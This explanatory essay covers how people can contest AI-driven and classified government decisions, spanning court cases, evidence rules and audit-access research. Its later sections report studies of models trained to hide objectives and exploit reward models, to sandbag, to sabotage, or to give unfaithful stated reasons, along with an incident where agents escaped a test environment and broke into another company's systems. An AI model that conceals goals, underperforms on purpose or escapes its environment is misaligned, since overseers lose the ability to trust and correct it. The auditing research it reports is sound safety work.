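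Hundreds of claimants could compare what had happened in their branches, which an excluded party usually cannot do. Their lawyers therefore knew what to look for in the log, and the log supported the claimants' accounts. Misra made the same complaint about the same software, but she was alone in a criminal court and did not have the documents. An advocate who could see only one person's file would be in much the same position as her expert, which is a good reason to ask for a system's fault records before its code.

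### How often courts grant access

The only systematic count, by Cen and colleagues, identified 24 criminal cases in which the defence fought for TrueAllele's source code, and judges refused in 21. They usually refused under several legal tests for scientific evidence, so the choice of test probably made little difference. The three disclosure orders were all fairly recent, and in each case the defence could point to errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software, so access in earlier cases had made later access more likely.

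The 24 cases all concern one company's product, so the refusal rate may not hold for other software. The researchers assembled the study's wider set of cases less systematically, from cases they knew, a casebook, news reports and searches. It shows how parties argue about access but not how often they win.

Across that wider set, they describe a circular problem in which a litigant cannot justify a request without evidence about the system, and the company need not provide that evidence until the litigant justifies the request. Excluded parties face a similar problem, but a special advocate who has read the closed material can at least make a specific request.

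### Proposed Rule 707

American rule-makers have been considering whether the side that offers an AI output in court should first have to prove it reliable. Federal evidence rules already require this of expert witnesses, but they leave a gap when a non-expert presents the output, such as a police officer who ran a facial recognition search without knowing how it works. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example that no rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

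A proposed Rule 707 would have applied the standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence. It drew two public hearings and more than 70 written comments. Some people thought it premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that prosecutors were already using AI outputs without experts. Many found the term "machine-generated" too broad. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association called the rule redundant.

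In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to advance proposed Rule 707 for now. Its redraft covers only "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. A judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, and the other side would have to get reasonable notice. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was at least three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

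Even if judges adopted the redraft, it would not give anyone a right to inspect a system, though it might help indirectly because a party that has to prove reliability has a reason to produce its test results. It would not help a person before the Alien Terrorist Removal Court, where the federal rules of evidence do not apply.

### The companies' case for secrecy

Software companies have a real interest in secrecy. Code is expensive to write but easy to copy, and a court order cannot undo a leak. The few people qualified to review a specialised program may well work for its competitors, and a company whose product appears in dozens of trials has to trust new reviewers each time.

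Companies also argue that reading the code is a poor way to check a program, and that running it on samples of known origin is a better test of its accuracy. Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, said that the program had about 170,000 lines of code and that a reviewer reading ten lines an hour would need more than eight years to finish.

A protective order addresses most of the worry about leaks. Judges use such orders in patent cases between direct rivals, who have much more to gain from copying code than a murder defendant's expert does. Rowe and Prior note that trade-secret law exists partly to let owners share information without losing their rights to it. They propose that government agencies negotiate terms for limited disclosure before they buy a system, while the vendor still wants the sale. But an agency that buys software off the shelf, or from the only supplier, may have little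 power to insist on such terms. Idaho went further in 2019 and ended trade-secret protection for the risk tools its courts use before trial.

The argument about testing is stronger, but it supports a different kind of access more than it supports secrecy. Adams found the fault in New York's program by reading its code, after validation studies had missed it. Houston's expert read code and could not reproduce the scores. ProPublica and Michigan's auditors found their patterns by comparing outputs with what had happened. Reading code and comparing outputs catch different errors. Researchers have since run controlled experiments on how much access an auditor needs.

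The terms of access matter as much as the permission, because a reviewer who depends on the other side's equipment can lose work even if everyone acts in good faith. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, the company let the newspaper's side search its training data on machines it controlled. After the searchers had spent more than 150 hours there, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and results on one machine. They recovered much of the data, but without the file names and folders that made it usable. OpenAI blamed the newspaper's side.

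### A test for deciding how much to disclose

Cen and colleagues propose that judges settle such disputes in three steps. The judge first compares what each side has, including the model, its data and documents, usage logs, expertise and computing power. The request fails if the person could prove the claim without more access, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.

The judge next works out the minimum access needed to reproduce the harm the person alleges. If a job applicant claims that a program rejects too many women, the minimum might be the ability to run it on a sample of applications. The person may ask for more than the minimum, provided that

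benefit of the requested access ÷ its risk to the company ≥ benefit of the minimum access ÷ its risk.

The benefit is roughly what the person would have to spend to get the same capability independently. The risk depends on the secret's value and the chance of a leak. If the minimum access is worth $200,000 to the applicant and exposes the company to an expected loss of $20,000, the ratio is 10. A request for the full code, worth $500,000 but with an expected loss of $100,000, has a ratio of 5 and fails.

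The company can offer a substitute, such as supervised testing, if it serves the same purpose and has at least as good a ratio. It can also keep its secret and let the court draw an unfavourable conclusion.

The division is less precise than it looks. The company knows most about the damage a leak would do and has a strong incentive to exaggerate it. Replacement cost is also a poor measure of benefit, because a huge model would be very expensive to copy even if copying it proved nothing. The guaranteed minimum is more useful, since the person receives it whatever the result of the division. It serves the same purpose for software as the gist does for secret allegations. For the traveller, it might mean running the visa system with and without the three trips and comparing the scores, which would not require anyone to read the code.

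### Trade secrets before a judge: *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The EU's Court of Justice took another approach in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the firm that ran the check, would not explain it properly, citing trade secrecy. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

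In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the firm had used her data to reach the result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the traveller had this right, the explanation might be that the application would have scored as medium risk without the three trips.

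A company that claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the court or the data protection regulator, which weighs the two sides' rights and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access when it would endanger a business secret, and the court held that a country cannot fix the balance in advance.

The ruling stops companies from deciding for themselves what counts as secret. Its reach is limited, however, because EU data protection law does not cover national security and British courts no longer have to follow new EU judgments. A judge or regulator still reads the disputed material and hears from the company that wants to keep it secret, and the ruling does not require anyone who has seen the material to argue for the customer.

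## Classified and security-related AI decisions

The Austrian customer knew that she had been denied a phone contract because of an automated credit check, but the refused traveller has only a letter that mentions security grounds. Many people whom governments refuse, detain or search know no more than the traveller does. Official lists, leaks and sworn testimony give outsiders some idea of which tools officials use, but these sources are not equally reliable.

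Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, cites the 2025 federal inventory, in which American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as "high-impact". Agencies do not have to list national security systems, so the inventory is a fair guide to the tools immigration officers use but contains almost no information about those of the intelligence agencies.

### American immigration and border tools

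In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was starting to use AI to review tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. The programme, "Catch and Revoke", aimed to cancel the visas of people who appeared to support Hamas. In July witnesses at a federal trial in Boston testified about how officials had picked some of the students and academics they wanted to deport. Homeland Security analysts had compiled reports on them, taking most of the names from Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it accuses of hatred of Israel or Jews. This testimony was about analysts working through names and did not establish whether AI had been used to search accounts. The judge ruled in September that the deportation policy violated the First Amendment. In October three unions sued over what they said was AI-assisted monitoring of visa holders' opinions.

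Officials have admitted to a much simpler search. In spring 2025 they ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a national crime database and got roughly 6,400 matches. They then ended thousands of students' immigration records, sometimes over minor offences or charges that a court had dismissed. Students sued across the country, dozens of judges granted temporary orders, and in late April the government began restoring the records. The students could challenge this quickly because their universities saw that the records had been ended, and because the students knew their own criminal histories.

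The best evidence on an immigration scoring tool comes from New York. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain or release the people it arrested. Records obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union showed that ICE released about 47% of the people rated low risk between 2013 and mid-2017, but only about 3% after that. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had changed the software so that it no longer recommended release. In March 2020 a federal judge ordered ICE to stop its blanket refusals. The detainees did not need to prove any particular score wrong, because the drop in the release rate showed that the scores no longer affected ICE's decisions.

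ICE also uses a "Hurricane Score", which rates from one to five how likely a person under its supervision is to abscond. The Department of Homeland Security lists the tool in its inventory and maintains that officers make the decisions. The listing confirms that the tool exists but is not evidence that it is accurate.

Watchlists rely on older technology. Officials nominate people, and computers compare the names with passenger lists. The Transportation Security Administration's Quiet Skies programme applied rules to travel data to pick out passengers who were not on a watchlist. The homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, ended it in June 2025, saying it had cost about $200 million a year and had not stopped any terrorist attacks.

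Travellers who suspect a watchlist problem can complain to a Homeland Security redress office, which usually will not confirm whether their name is on a list. American citizens barred from flying can learn a little more, within the limits the court accepted in *Kashem*. In *FBI v Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the government could not end a citizen's lawsuit merely by removing him from the No Fly List and promising not to relist him based on the information it then had. The ruling makes it harder for the government to avoid having its evidence tested by backing down at the last moment, as prosecutors did in the ShotSpotter case.

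Since 2025, ICE officers have used a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that photographs a person and searches government databases for a matching face. Homeland Security confirmed in the inventory that the app is in use. According to 404 Media, an officer testified in an Oregon case that two scans of the same detained woman returned two different names. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE told the committee that officers could treat a match as definitive even if a birth certificate contradicted it. Thompson is a critic describing a private briefing, so his statement is weaker evidence than the officer's testimony.

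A regulator that rules against a face-recognition company may be unable to enforce the ruling. Clearview AI, which built its search engine from photographs on the web, has not complied with European privacy fines. Pi and colleagues attribute this to the company's lack of an office or assets in the EU.

### Vetting travellers with intercepted messages

The closest precedent for testing the traveller's refusal is from the FISA Court, which in 2023 approved the use of intercepted messages to vet foreigners and reviewed changes to the practice in 2024 and 2025. Most of the public detail comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog. The board had only one member when its staff published their findings in April 2026, so no quorum voted on them.

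PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) describes how the National Vetting Center coordinates checks on foreigners who want to enter the United States. At the center's request, the National Security Agency (NSA) searches raw Section 702 data for links between an applicant and terrorism or drug trafficking. The State Department or Homeland Security then decides whether to admit the person. Only the NSA has court permission to search the raw data for this purpose, and it may not vet anyone it knows to be in the United States.

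ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* confirmed that the searches also cover people seeking immigration benefits. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, by the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), lists "suspicionless immigrant vetting using semi-automated processes" among the questions on which amici have advised the court. The official accounts describe database queries, which need not involve AI. These queries are a simpler problem than the traveller's risk score because there is no model to explain.

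The government proposed the searches in October 2021, and the court approved them in April 2023 after considering whether they complied with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The ACLU's *Government Releases New Court Opinions Highlighting Further Abuse of Warrantless FISA Surveillance* called the vetting a dramatic expansion that Congress had never authorised. Congress weakened that objection in 2024, when it told the government to have search rules that allow it to vet every foreigner applying to travel, though it did not require vetting them all.

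The government then asked to look for links to drugs as well as terrorism. The court appointed amici on 23 July 2024, four days after receiving the new rules, and asked them two questions, one of them about vetting. According to ODNI (2025), that question was whether the NSA's revised rules for searching the data and protecting Americans' information complied with the surveillance law and the Fourth Amendment. In September the court held that they did. It also said it was satisfied with how the NSA had dealt with certain "incidents" in the vetting process, which ODNI does not describe.

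The amici had more success the following year, when the government sought a new category of surveillance aimed at the drug trade. They warned that it would expose many more Americans' details to the vetting searches. In February 2025 the court found the agencies' rules deficient on narrow grounds. According to ODNI, the NSA and the CIA had not applied the law's stricter necessity test to information about Americans. The court approved the programme in April.

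The government also tightened the vetting rules in response to the amici's concern. When a search turns up information about an American, the NSA can normally pass it on only if it appears to contain significant foreign intelligence and is necessary to protect against terrorism or the drug trade. PCLOB's staff cite this change as a recent example of the amici's influence. *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, also credits an amicus with the limits, but it is a commentary on the PCLOB report and so isn't independent confirmation.

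The post raises the concern that the limits may be excessive. If intelligence links an applicant to an American drug smuggler, border officials might reasonably want to know the smuggler's name. The post concedes that outsiders may not have enough facts to argue about the process because so much of it is classified.

The amici contested the government's legal authority and its privacy rules. No public account suggests that they contested the accuracy of a result about a particular applicant, and the court had not asked them to. According to EPIC, the court had appointed amici 29 times by the end of 2023, never in an application to watch an individual.

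The amici also argued on behalf of Americans, not the people under scrutiny. Suppose the NSA linked the traveller to a smuggler because both had called the same clinic in the border town. The 2025 limits might keep an American nurse's name out of the report to the visa officer, but they would not correct the inference. They might even remove the detail that would have made the call look innocent.

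The public documents also do not show how often the searches link an applicant to the wrong person. The NSA told PCLOB that adding drug links had been "monumental" for its ability to identify suspicious applicants, but this is the agency's praise for its own programme and includes no error rate. PCLOB's staff suggested that the vetting might fall short of what Congress wanted. That suggestion is more likely to lead to pressure for wider searches than for a check on their accuracy.

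It is unclear which vetting rules apply now because the government is still withholding the court's March 2026 opinion, which EPIC has sued to obtain. Congress is debating whether to require a warrant before officials search for Americans' messages, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that this requirement would not benefit foreigners.

### A European right to examine the match

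The EU's Court of Justice directly addressed individual results in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, June 2022). A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to national police units, whose computers compare it with databases of wanted people and with criteria meant to pick out unknown suspects. A Belgian human rights group argued that this violated the rights to privacy and data protection. The court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly.

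European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019 showed that staff who checked the automated matches had rejected them for at least five out of every six people identified. The court required a person to review each match before the police act on it, under clear rules that every reviewer applies in the same way. The criteria must not discriminate and must take account of evidence both for and against the passenger.

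The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight given to each, without human review. It reasoned that if nobody can work out why a program produced a match, the passenger cannot challenge it effectively in court. A model that engineers train, test and then freeze may fall outside the ban because it does not change itself, but its matches could be just as difficult to explain.

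Passengers need not see the criteria when officials first act on a match. But they must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue. If they sue, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passengers must have the same opportunity, except where state security is at risk.

In the visa case, that exception could mean that the judge studied the criteria while the traveller saw nothing. The court did not require member states to appoint a cleared advocate, so the judge might hear only from the officials who ran the system. This is close to what the Supreme Court of Canada rejected in *Charkaoui*. Still, a judge with a duty to examine the program has more to work with than the FISA Court's amici had, because examining how the match arose leads the judge to ask whether it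 was right.

In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police combine their databases and search them for connections. Police in Hesse did this with a platform from the American company Palantir. The court held that combining data in this way can produce new knowledge about a person and therefore needs its own justification, even if the police collected each item lawfully. It found that both laws put too few limits on the data and methods and allowed the analysis without requiring enough evidence of danger.

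Germany's Federal Constitutional Court singled out self-learning systems because they can depart from their original programming and become hard to follow. It struck down Hamburg's provision on automated police data analysis and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own. As in the FISA Court's reviews, nobody tested a result about an individual person.

The German complainants did not have to prove that the police had analysed their data. In Germany, people can challenge a law that authorises secret measures if they are reasonably likely to be affected, because otherwise hardly anyone could. American judges are stricter. In *Clapper v Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and campaigners because they could not show that the government was certain to intercept their messages.

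### An undisclosed face match in Canada

*Barre v Canada* (2022) is the clearest case of people contesting a suspected AI output in an immigration decision. Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh had won refugee status as Somalis. The government later asked a tribunal to cancel that status, alleging that they were Kenyans who had entered Canada on study permits. The government relied on comparisons between photographs of the women and the Kenyan students.

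The women suspected that officials had used Clearview AI, and they pointed to research showing that face recognition makes more mistakes with darker-skinned women. The government would not reveal how it had made the comparisons, citing a provision of Canada's Privacy Act that lets investigators protect their techniques. The tribunal accepted this and cancelled the women's status.

The Federal Court overturned the decision and sent the case back for a new hearing. It held that the tribunal had been wrong to let the government rely on the comparisons while keeping the method secret, because the Privacy Act provision did not settle what a fair hearing required. The judge did not decide whether officials had used software or whether the photographs showed the same people.

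Unlike the refused traveller, the women had seen the photographs and could dispute the likeness. They needed to know the method mainly to show how much weight the match deserved. A special advocate could have argued the same point in a closed hearing, but the women themselves knew where they had been when the Kenyan students entered Canada.

### Exemptions that can stop a challenge

The EU's AI Act classes many tools for border control, asylum and policing as high-risk. Deployers will have to tell people when such a system helps to make a decision about them, with exceptions for police work, and people will be able to ask for an explanation of its role. These duties do not apply yet. Police and migration authorities will register their systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

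The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The word "exclusively" could matter in the traveller's case, because if an intelligence agency built the scoring system and the immigration service also used it for ordinary border control, the Act would cover the second use. To rely on the Act, the traveller would have to find out that the two agencies shared a system.

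The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed Britain's rules on automated decisions from February 2026. It gives organisations more freedom to make important decisions automatically, unless the decisions use especially sensitive data. People have the right to be told about an important decision, make representations, have a human review it and contest the result, but only if the original decision was made without "meaningful human involvement".

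The visa official read the file and signed the refusal, so the Home Office would probably argue that the rules on automated decisions do not apply. The traveller could answer that an official who always follows the score is not meaningfully involved. To prove this, the traveller would need to know how often officials had departed from the score in other cases, and only the Home Office has those figures. Similar evidence undid ICE's assessment in New York.

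The British rules have two further exemptions. Police can withhold the safeguards to protect an investigation or public safety, but an official must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable. Data protection rights also do not apply when national security requires an exemption, and a minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence of the need. A person directly affected by the certificate can appeal to a tribunal, but only if they know it exists.

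American policy makes a similar exception for national security. A White House memorandum of April 2025, which does not apply to national security systems, directs agencies to adopt AI faster. It also requires them to test high-impact systems before using them and to give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. It dropped the 2024 version's instruction to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them.

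The Biden administration issued separate rules for national security AI in October 2024. They prohibited agencies from letting AI make the final decision on whether to admit a foreigner and required extra safeguards for uses that could seriously affect individuals. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the AI policies he had inherited. The 2024 rules gave nobody a right to sue, and a president can change such rules in a classified document.

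Many visa applicants would never benefit from these rules or from a cleared advocate, because American courts generally refuse to review a consular officer's decision. In *Department of State v Muñoz* (2024), an American citizen challenged the refusal of a visa to her Salvadoran husband. The consulate at first cited only a broad provision about unlawful activity. During the lawsuit, officials explained that they believed he belonged to the MS-13 gang, which the couple denied. The Supreme Court held that her marriage gave her no constitutional right to have him admitted, so she could not obtain a fuller review on that basis.

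### Finding out that AI was involved

Sales explains that a claimant in Britain can expect to learn little at the start. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons for their decisions, although statute or fairness may require reasons in particular cases. In judicial review, the court does not normally order the government to hand over documents. It relies instead on the government's duty of candour, which requires a full account of the relevant facts. Judges will generally refuse to question that account unless something suggests that it may be inaccurate.

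This works reasonably well if the government's lawyers know that software influenced the decision and recognise that this matters. But the official may have told the lawyers only about the file. If the Home Office described the traveller's score as a way of organising information, as the Canadian government did with Chinook, the traveller would have no obvious ground for asking more.

A special advocate could help with this problem, since the closed file might show the score even when the refusal letter does not. But the advocate joins the case only after the traveller decides to sue, and a traveller who saw no sign of an automated error may never do so. EU law requires an explanation earlier, because under the passenger-data ruling the authorities must make sure people understand enough to decide whether to go to court.

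Telling everyone when AI influenced a decision about them could warn a real suspect that the agencies were interested, and a smuggler who received enough notices might work out which routes attracted attention. Those are good reasons to keep a particular criterion secret, but weaker reasons for refusing to say that border officials use risk scores at all. Britain admitted that it used a visa streaming tool, and campaigners were able to challenge it without learning what it had done in an individual case.

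### Deeks's double black box

In her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, Deeks describes the AI system as a black box inside a second one, official secrecy. Together they can defeat the usual supervision. She asks whether officials can still use these systems lawfully and effectively, justify their decisions and answer for them.

Congressional committees, inspectors general and courts already struggle to oversee ordinary secrets, and few of their members have technical training. Officials can usually explain an ordinary secret to a cleared overseer, but they may be unable to explain a model's output, even if they want to, because the system produces a result without a reason they can check. The overseer then has to judge the agency's confidence in the system instead of the evidence for the decision.

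Her account applies better to some systems than others. A watchlist match, the student crime-database search and the NSA's vetting queries could all be explained in a few sentences, so secrecy was the main obstacle. A cleared lawyer who received the file and the search records would understand what had happened, and could ask whether the name or telephone number belonged to someone else. The amici never had that task, but the technology would not have prevented them from doing it.

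The opacity of the model itself matters more for a face match or a learned risk score. The agency's staff might answer all the questions from the traveller's advocate honestly without knowing why the three trips counted so heavily. The advocate would then need to find out whether testing the system from outside could reveal the error, or whether someone would have to examine the model itself.

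## Experiments on how much access it takes to test an AI system

The closed file in the traveller's case might contain only a number and the words "high risk". An advocate who doubted the number would have to ask for more, and the government would want a reason. Controlled experiments provide part of that reason. In most of them, researchers put a known fault into an AI system, give auditors limited access and count how many find it. The experiments therefore have a clear right answer, which court cases rarely do, but a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

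### Levels of access

| Level | What the outsider can do | In the visa case |
|---|---|---|
| Output alone | Read a result that the system has already produced | See the "high risk" score |
| Black-box access | Run the system on chosen inputs | Score the file with and without the three trips |
| White-box access | Study the weights and activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes an input) | Give an expert a copy of the model |
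| Outside-the-box access | Read the training data, code and test results | Read the contractor's testing records |

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add a grey-box level between black-box and white-box access, where the auditor sees only some of the system's internal numbers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much closer scrutiny than only running the system. That is compatible with *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which defends black-box access as the minimum because it produces direct evidence about the system in use.

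Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels, so an agency could hand over its test results and still refuse to let anyone run the system.

Time matters as well. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside bodies had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders often get only black-box access to the most advanced models, at the developer's discretion. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside inquiry after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. They could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

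### Testing a scoring system from outside

Many official tools are much simpler than these models. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on judges and risk scores and report that most criminal-justice tools now in use appear to rely on older statistical methods. The Public Safety Assessment, which some American courts use before trial, gives rounded weights to nine factors.

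If a score is the sum of nine weighted factors, a tester can recover every weight in ten runs, one for a baseline case and one for each factor changed. An advocate could then say exactly how much the three trips had added to the traveller's score. The tester would need more runs if the system returned only a band such as "high", or if one factor changed the effect of another.

Outsiders can test more complex scoring models in a similar way. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, and made 24 faulty copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had predictions that jumped arbitrarily at a certain age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. An AI auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could enter data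 for invented patients and read the predictions, but could not see inside the models.

The auditor examined each faulty copy three times and found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. A typical run took 16 minutes. All three misses involved the same copy, which had the smallest reversal. The faults were large, however, and many could turn a predicted risk of 20% into about 40% or about 8%. Seeing the weights of two sound models barely improved the auditor's description of them.

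The auditor also reported many false or trivial problems. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of these were real but small, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. The auditor reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the sound models. A government lawyer could fairly object that such an auditor would have found fault with almost any system. The advocate would need to confirm each suspected fault with further runs before taking it to the judge.

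The instructions also named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a short program written for the purpose found all 24 faults. The experiment is therefore limited as evidence about finding unknown faults, but this matters less for an advocate who already suspects that the three trips caused the high score.

Showing that a system treats a whole group differently takes many runs, and seeing the system's internal workings adds little. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, and measured how well an auditor could estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably powerful auditing program, using more test cases reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

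Suppose the visa system rates 20% of applicants from one country as high risk and 10% from another. With 100 test files from each country, the advocate's estimate of the 10-point gap would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so the advocate couldn't rule out a gap close to zero. With 400 files from each, the margin would fall to about five points.

Such a gap does not prove that the scores are wrong, since one group might pose a greater risk. To check, someone would have to compare the scores with what people later did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that this is difficult in criminal justice because researchers can see whether a released defendant offends, but not whether a jailed defendant would have done so if released. Similarly, no one can see whether a refused visitor would have caused harm. In one bail study, researchers partly solved the problem by using the random assignment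 of cases to lenient and strict judges. An advocate could try this only if the visa office assigned files at random and recorded who decided them.

### Checking that the output is genuine

An advocate may have to ask government staff to run the system and report the result. Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could tell when a developer had answered a query with the system's response to a different input. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no prediction averaged 0.5. The average rose to almost 0.7 as the auditor was also shown the raw score and then the internal layers.

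The researchers chose false responses that would look plausible, and each classifier had only five inputs, so the figures may not apply to a large security system. In a real case, the more likely problem is an honest mistake, such as staff running a newer version of the software than the one that scored the traveller. The advocate could start by asking staff to rerun the original file. If the new score differed from the one on record, the advocate would have a reason to doubt the result without anyone looking inside the system.

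None of these experiments tested tools that match names or faces. Two face scans of one woman in Oregon gave conflicting results, which suggests that repeated runs could help test those tools too.

### The search for a hidden objective

The best-known test of auditors involved a much harder problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the program that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this goal. They then asked four teams who did not know the goal to investigate.

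Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that the unsuccessful team could only run the model, whereas a successful team had the model's weights and training data. The teams' methods included testing the model's behaviour, using tools to read its internals, and searching the training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to the samples of training data.

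The exercise is good evidence that outsiders with enough access can find something hidden in a model. It is weaker evidence about which kind of access they needed, because only one team failed, and it lacked both the weights and the data. The task was also harder than a visa challenge in one respect, since the teams had to work out what was wrong with the whole model, while the traveller's advocate needs a reason to doubt one score.

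Human teams cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so researchers now also use AI auditors. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent solved the same exercise in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a second process combined the findings of many runs. Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were again key to success.

Access to a model's internals helped less in other experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as favouring one country's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI auditor had ten guesses to identify each model's behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58% with a tool that used another model to write many passages for the target to continue. White-box tools helped with some of the easier models, but on average made the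 auditor slightly worse on the models with the strongest training against confession. The auditor sometimes followed a tool's misleading output and stopped pursuing better ideas. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have surpassed, so stronger auditors may use the tools better.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues also had the most success with black-box methods. One was to write the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Not every interface allows this, so two auditors with "black-box access" may be able to run quite different tests.

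Auditors can also wrongly accuse honest models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team led by the UK AI Security Institute looked for models that deliberately performed badly on tests. The auditors had the models' weights and 160 hours to work, but they classified only one of five models correctly and suspected all three honest ones. After they were also allowed to retrain the models, they classified two correctly.

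*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result with models that did not try to hide their behaviour. Within two hours, a human working with an AI auditor correctly distinguished three saboteurs from two harmless models. The AI auditor's summary identified only one saboteur. The auditor had flagged clear examples from the other two, but these disappeared when it averaged thousands of conversations. The human found them by reading the most suspicious conversations. An advocate who received only a system's average error rates could miss a serious individual mistake in the same way.

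There is no obvious reason why the security tools described so far would conceal how they work, so ordinary faults in them may be easier to find than these hidden behaviours. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that a tool that helps auditors find implanted behaviours may not help them find natural ones.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

If a language model read the traveller's file and recommended refusal, the advocate might receive its written reasons. Researchers can test whether such reasons are faithful, meaning that they mention what influenced the answer. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

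Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 openly available models with 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. An earlier study that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. All these models are now fairly old, and the wide range suggests that a court should not assume one model's rate applies to another.

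A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working notes, the text they produce before answering, but in only about 28.6% of the final answers, which are the part people usually read. Keyword searches are crude, and Young reports that different ways of classifying the same cases produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, but the gap here is about 59 points. An advocate who receives only the final answer could easily miss a factor that the working notes mention.

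*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this way of measuring faithfulness, arguing that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. A person who changes their mind after hearing a colleague's opinion may likewise give honest reasons without mentioning the colleague. But someone challenging a decision usually wants to know what changed the outcome, so these omissions matter even if the reasoning counts as faithful.

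The advocate can remove the trips from the file and run the model again, several times if its answers vary, instead of relying on the stated reasons. If the recommendation changes, the trips mattered, regardless of the written reasons. An additive score leaves less room for inaccurate reasons, because anyone with the weights can calculate each factor's contribution.

### How well officials correct AI advice

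The Home Office might answer that an official would have caught a bad score. Most of the evidence on human review comes from American criminal courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first field experiment to randomly vary whether judges received a risk assessment. It covered 1,891 cases and used the Public Safety Assessment. Judges who received the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without them.

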